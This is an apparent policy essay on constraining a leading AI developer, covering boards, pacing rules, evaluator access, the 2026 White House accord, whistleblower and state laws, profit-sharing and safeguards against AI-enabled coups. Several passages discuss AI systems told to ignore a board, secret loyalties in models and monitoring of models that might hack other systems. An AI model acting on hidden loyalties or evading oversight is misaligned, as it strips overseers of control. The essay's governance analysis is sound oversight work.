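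OpenAI's foundation could restrain both investors and managers, because neither group can appoint the company's directors. Its predecessor had similar authority in 2023 but lost a dispute with investors and managers, who acted together. The attorneys general have made the foundation's powers over safety more explicit and harder to remove quietly, but they couldn't require staff to stay or investors to provide more money. Alphabet's structure protects Page and Brin from outside shareholders but doesn't protect DeepMind from Alphabet.

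These differences would matter more at a developer nine months ahead of its rivals. It would have less to fear from investors, so protecting the founders from them would add little, and a check on the founders would become more important. Staff would also have less influence if AI systems did most of their work, so a board might be able to dismiss a chief executive without the company collapsing within days. But if the chief executive controlled those systems and told them to ignore the board, even a valid vote might not remove the chief executive from power.

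## Outside constraints on a leading developer

Trustees and directors have no power over rival companies, and they know only what their own managers tell them. Governments and outside evaluators could help with both problems. Some proposals are meant to reduce the pressure to race, and others would reveal what a developer does in private or prevent it from holding all the power and profit.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody added new safeguards. With practical countermeasures, their estimate was 10% or less for competition but still above 10% for concentrated power. These figures are only averages of opinion, but they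 suggest that competition may be easier to fix than concentrated power.

### Common rules on pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments in an open letter to make it possible to set common rules on the pace of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh describe the signatories as computer scientists and put their number at more than 1,300. They say the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Governments need those tools first because they can't enforce a pace of development without being able to measure it.

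The AI Futures Project has suggested four rules. The table follows *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which also lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Rule | Example | What a regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving frontier models | All computing power serves customers | That no chips train or improve a model |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips, and the published research |
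| Delay before new models can do AI research | Nine months | Which model the researchers use |
| Limit on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days is a much shorter version of the research delay.

The limit on risk addresses the danger most directly, but it is the hardest to apply. A regulator would also not want to delay its own country's developers so long that a foreign rival overtakes them. Gan therefore asks whether the regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and never to delay a model by more than 12 months.

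In his scenario, the last model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers have to halve its risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if every chip is used for safety research, or a little over 17 months in all. Development can take at most 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay), so the regulator might keep both promises. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is only half as productive as he assumes, the halvings take more than 34 months and the regulator has to break one of the promises.

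Waiting may sacrifice less than it seems, because developers keep adding chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule, shifted by a year, with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version of this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. These figures, like Gan's for the race, are only illustrative.

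A rule that applies to every developer can lengthen or erase a leader's advantage, depending on its wording. If the leader is nine months ahead and everyone has to work at half speed, its nearest rival needs 18 months to reach the leader's present capability, so the lead doubles. If nobody may go beyond a certain level of capability until they can show that it is safe, the leader stops there and the rival can catch up in nine months. A leader would prefer the half-speed rule, so its support for common rules would be better evidence of benevolence if it also accepted a fixed limit.

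A common rule also has to cover foreign developers or leave them only a limited time to catch up. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*), but neither step limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### What an evaluator must see

Regulators can't enforce any of these rules if a developer can hide its best model. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI still have less access than employees do.

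An evaluator needs to test the newest internal model, including versions without the customer filters, and to see how the company trained it. Records of chip use are just as important. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, it moved most of the computing power to other models. Outsiders could not have discovered this from its product releases. An evaluator should also get raw test results and be able to question the testing staff without a manager present. To look for a secret loyalty, the evaluator would have to examine the training data and the instructions that executives give the models.

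Evaluators also have to be free to publish. A company can reasonably remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. But if it can suppress unfavourable conclusions, the public can't learn much from the favourable ones that get published. Evaluators should at least be able to say, without asking permission, whether they saw everything they requested. They also need a government office where they can report findings too dangerous to publish.

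The best objection to outside evaluation is that evaluators may depend on the company they judge. Drivers in New York could take their business elsewhere, so garages passed cars that should have failed inspection. An evaluator that a developer chooses, pays and can dismiss has a similar reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers.

A leading developer is harder to inspect when its AI is much better than anything the evaluators have. They could use the developer's own models to help, but those might be the models they suspect. Evaluators would do better to start while the gap is small, when they can still understand the company's systems and notice if it begins to withhold things.

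### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign.

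Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains the four layers of control described in the one-page accord. A company monitors its models during training and use, for example to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

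Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish their audit results. It also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model.

The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

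Independent directors can face pressure from outside the company too. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November during a scandal, and the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the board reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The dispute wasn't about model safety, but it is a poor sign for an agreement that depends on directors resisting outside pressure.

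Gan's more basic objection is that each company remains free to choose its own pace, so it gains as much as before from speeding up. In his model, if safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would race faster, which would bring it back up to 66%. Making the accord's four layers compulsory by law would not change this incentive.

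Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits work. The audits could help prepare for a limit on pace, which would need auditors who already know the companies. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Competition law may complicate this, although US guidance weighs the benefits and harms of joint standards rather than banning them outright.

### Employees who report wrongdoing

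An employee may already have seen a problem that evaluators may not know to look for. California protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it. A Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems and require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

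Legal protection doesn't remove the financial risk of speaking out, which Daniel Kokotajlo accepted when he left OpenAI. An employee may also be unsure whether a troubling test result counts as wrongdoing, particularly if the company has broken no law. A regulator that accepts confidential reports of serious danger, even if they describe nothing illegal, would make it easier to decide whether to speak out.

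This protection would weaken as a leading developer automated its work. If AI systems replaced most researchers, few people would be left to notice misconduct, and those few would probably be close to the executives.

### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion at October's rate of revenue. That is less than half the revenue the company would have missed in the third quarter if its sales had stopped growing.

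An order to withdraw a model would hurt a leading developer more than the fine. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so the developer could avoid much of it by using its best model only for its own research.

California's frontier AI law covers some of this internal use. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their safety rules, report serious incidents, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules and generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a law on audits.

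These laws make it harder to hide a danger, but the fines are small for a leading developer. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, and New York can charge up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic earns $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The laws will work mainly by drawing attention from the public and other regulators. A company worried about its reputation may take that attention seriously, but an unchecked leader may not.

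The federal government's own review of frontier models is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for examining these models before release, PPC Land reports. He had revoked President Biden's AI order, which was mandatory, 17 months earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order, according to Fortune (2026). A leading developer could decline the review, or avoid it by never releasing the model.

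Developers can also help weaken a law without breaking it. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. The state replaced the Act before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

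### What Congress could add

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, comes closest to a law designed for a developer that is far ahead. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this covers internal use, a leader couldn't avoid suspension by keeping the model private. But the Secretary would have to show that the danger was imminent, and by then it might be too late. The Secretary also works for the president, who might want the model for the government.

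A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a system caused certain catastrophes.

The November elections improved the prospects for such bills. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump, who in September rejected a slowdown.

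Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November she published an outline under which stricter state laws would still apply, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Politico reported that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

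### Sharing the profits

A developer could obey all these safety laws and still keep all its profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which a developer promises to give away a large share of any future profits that amount to a substantial fraction of world output. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer promised to give away half of its annual profits above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the developer made $3 trillion in profit, it would have to give away $900 billion.

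A developer gives up little by signing while such profits are only a remote possibility, so the promise has to come early. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise, and the company dropped it before it had to pay anything out. A contract that beneficiaries could enforce in court would be harder to drop. But a developer could still keep its declared profits low by spending everything on chips, and one powerful enough to ignore the courts could refuse to pay.

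A windfall clause could help long before anyone paid, because a smaller prize gives developers less reason to race. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from a half to a quarter of what developers stand to gain lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The clause could have a similar effect if every developer signed it and expected to pay.

Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal, open global investment, would spread the gains from AGI by letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the private companies developing it. Those companies would operate under their government's rules. The plan relies on existing company law and property rights, so it would be easier to start than a new international organisation.

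Anthropic's share sale was a small step in this direction, but it shows the plan's main weakness. The public bought about 5% of the company, while the founders kept a majority of the votes. Buyers will get a share of any profits the company distributes, but they have almost no say in how it uses its models. People without savings get nothing unless their government invests for them. Foreign owners would also depend on the leader's home government to respect their property, though widespread ownership would give many people a reason to object if it didn't.

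### A public project

A government could also build frontier AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in their model that a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private developers to be more careful. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so they have room to work on both safety and capability.

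A public project would struggle to restrain a leader that was nine months ahead. It would have to catch up first, which would be expensive. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $37 billion a year. The project might also have to hurry, which would defeat its purpose. Taking over the leading company would be quicker, but it would give the government the concentrated power that Davidson and Hadshar worried a single Western project would create. An international project could divide that power among several countries, provided that none of them could take the models and chips for itself. The host country would be best placed to take them.

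### Safeguards against a power grab

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for developers and governments in their report on AI-enabled coups. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a takeover, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and keep any one executive from using the best models without oversight. Governments would put similar rules into law and into their contracts, and buy AI from several companies so that no single supplier controlled their systems.

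Buying from several companies protects a government only if their models are about equally good. If one developer is nine months ahead, an army that also buys from the other companies gets weaker systems from them and may be tempted to rely on the leader alone. A government could reduce this temptation by requiring the leader to give courts, legislators and independent researchers access to its best models. They could then use comparable AI to examine what the company and the executive branch were doing.

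Most outside constraints work only if someone can make the developer obey. Today, a company nine months ahead of its rivals could lobby against a law or delay an inspection, but it probably couldn't openly defy the state. That could change if its AI made it indispensable to the government, or let it produce its own chips and defend its own data centres. Governments therefore need to have enforcement powers, and to have used them at least once, before any developer gets that far.

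### Incumbents and governments

Some critics of pacing warn that government intervention would mainly protect already large companies. Audits and safety reports cost a big developer relatively little, and a uniform speed limit preserves its lead. The FRONTIER Act reduces the compliance burden on smaller developers by covering only those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a scale very few companies can afford. It helps a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leader less. A capability ceiling would be better for newcomers than a speed limit, because they could keep improving until they reached it.

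The other objection is that a government strong enough to restrain a leading developer may use that strength badly. An official with the power to suspend a model could use it to punish a developer, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic. This is a good reason to divide the power. A court could review each emergency order, Congress could see the evidence, and evaluators could report to more than one agency. Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act would also divide power, by letting states keep stricter rules even if the federal government stopped enforcing its own.
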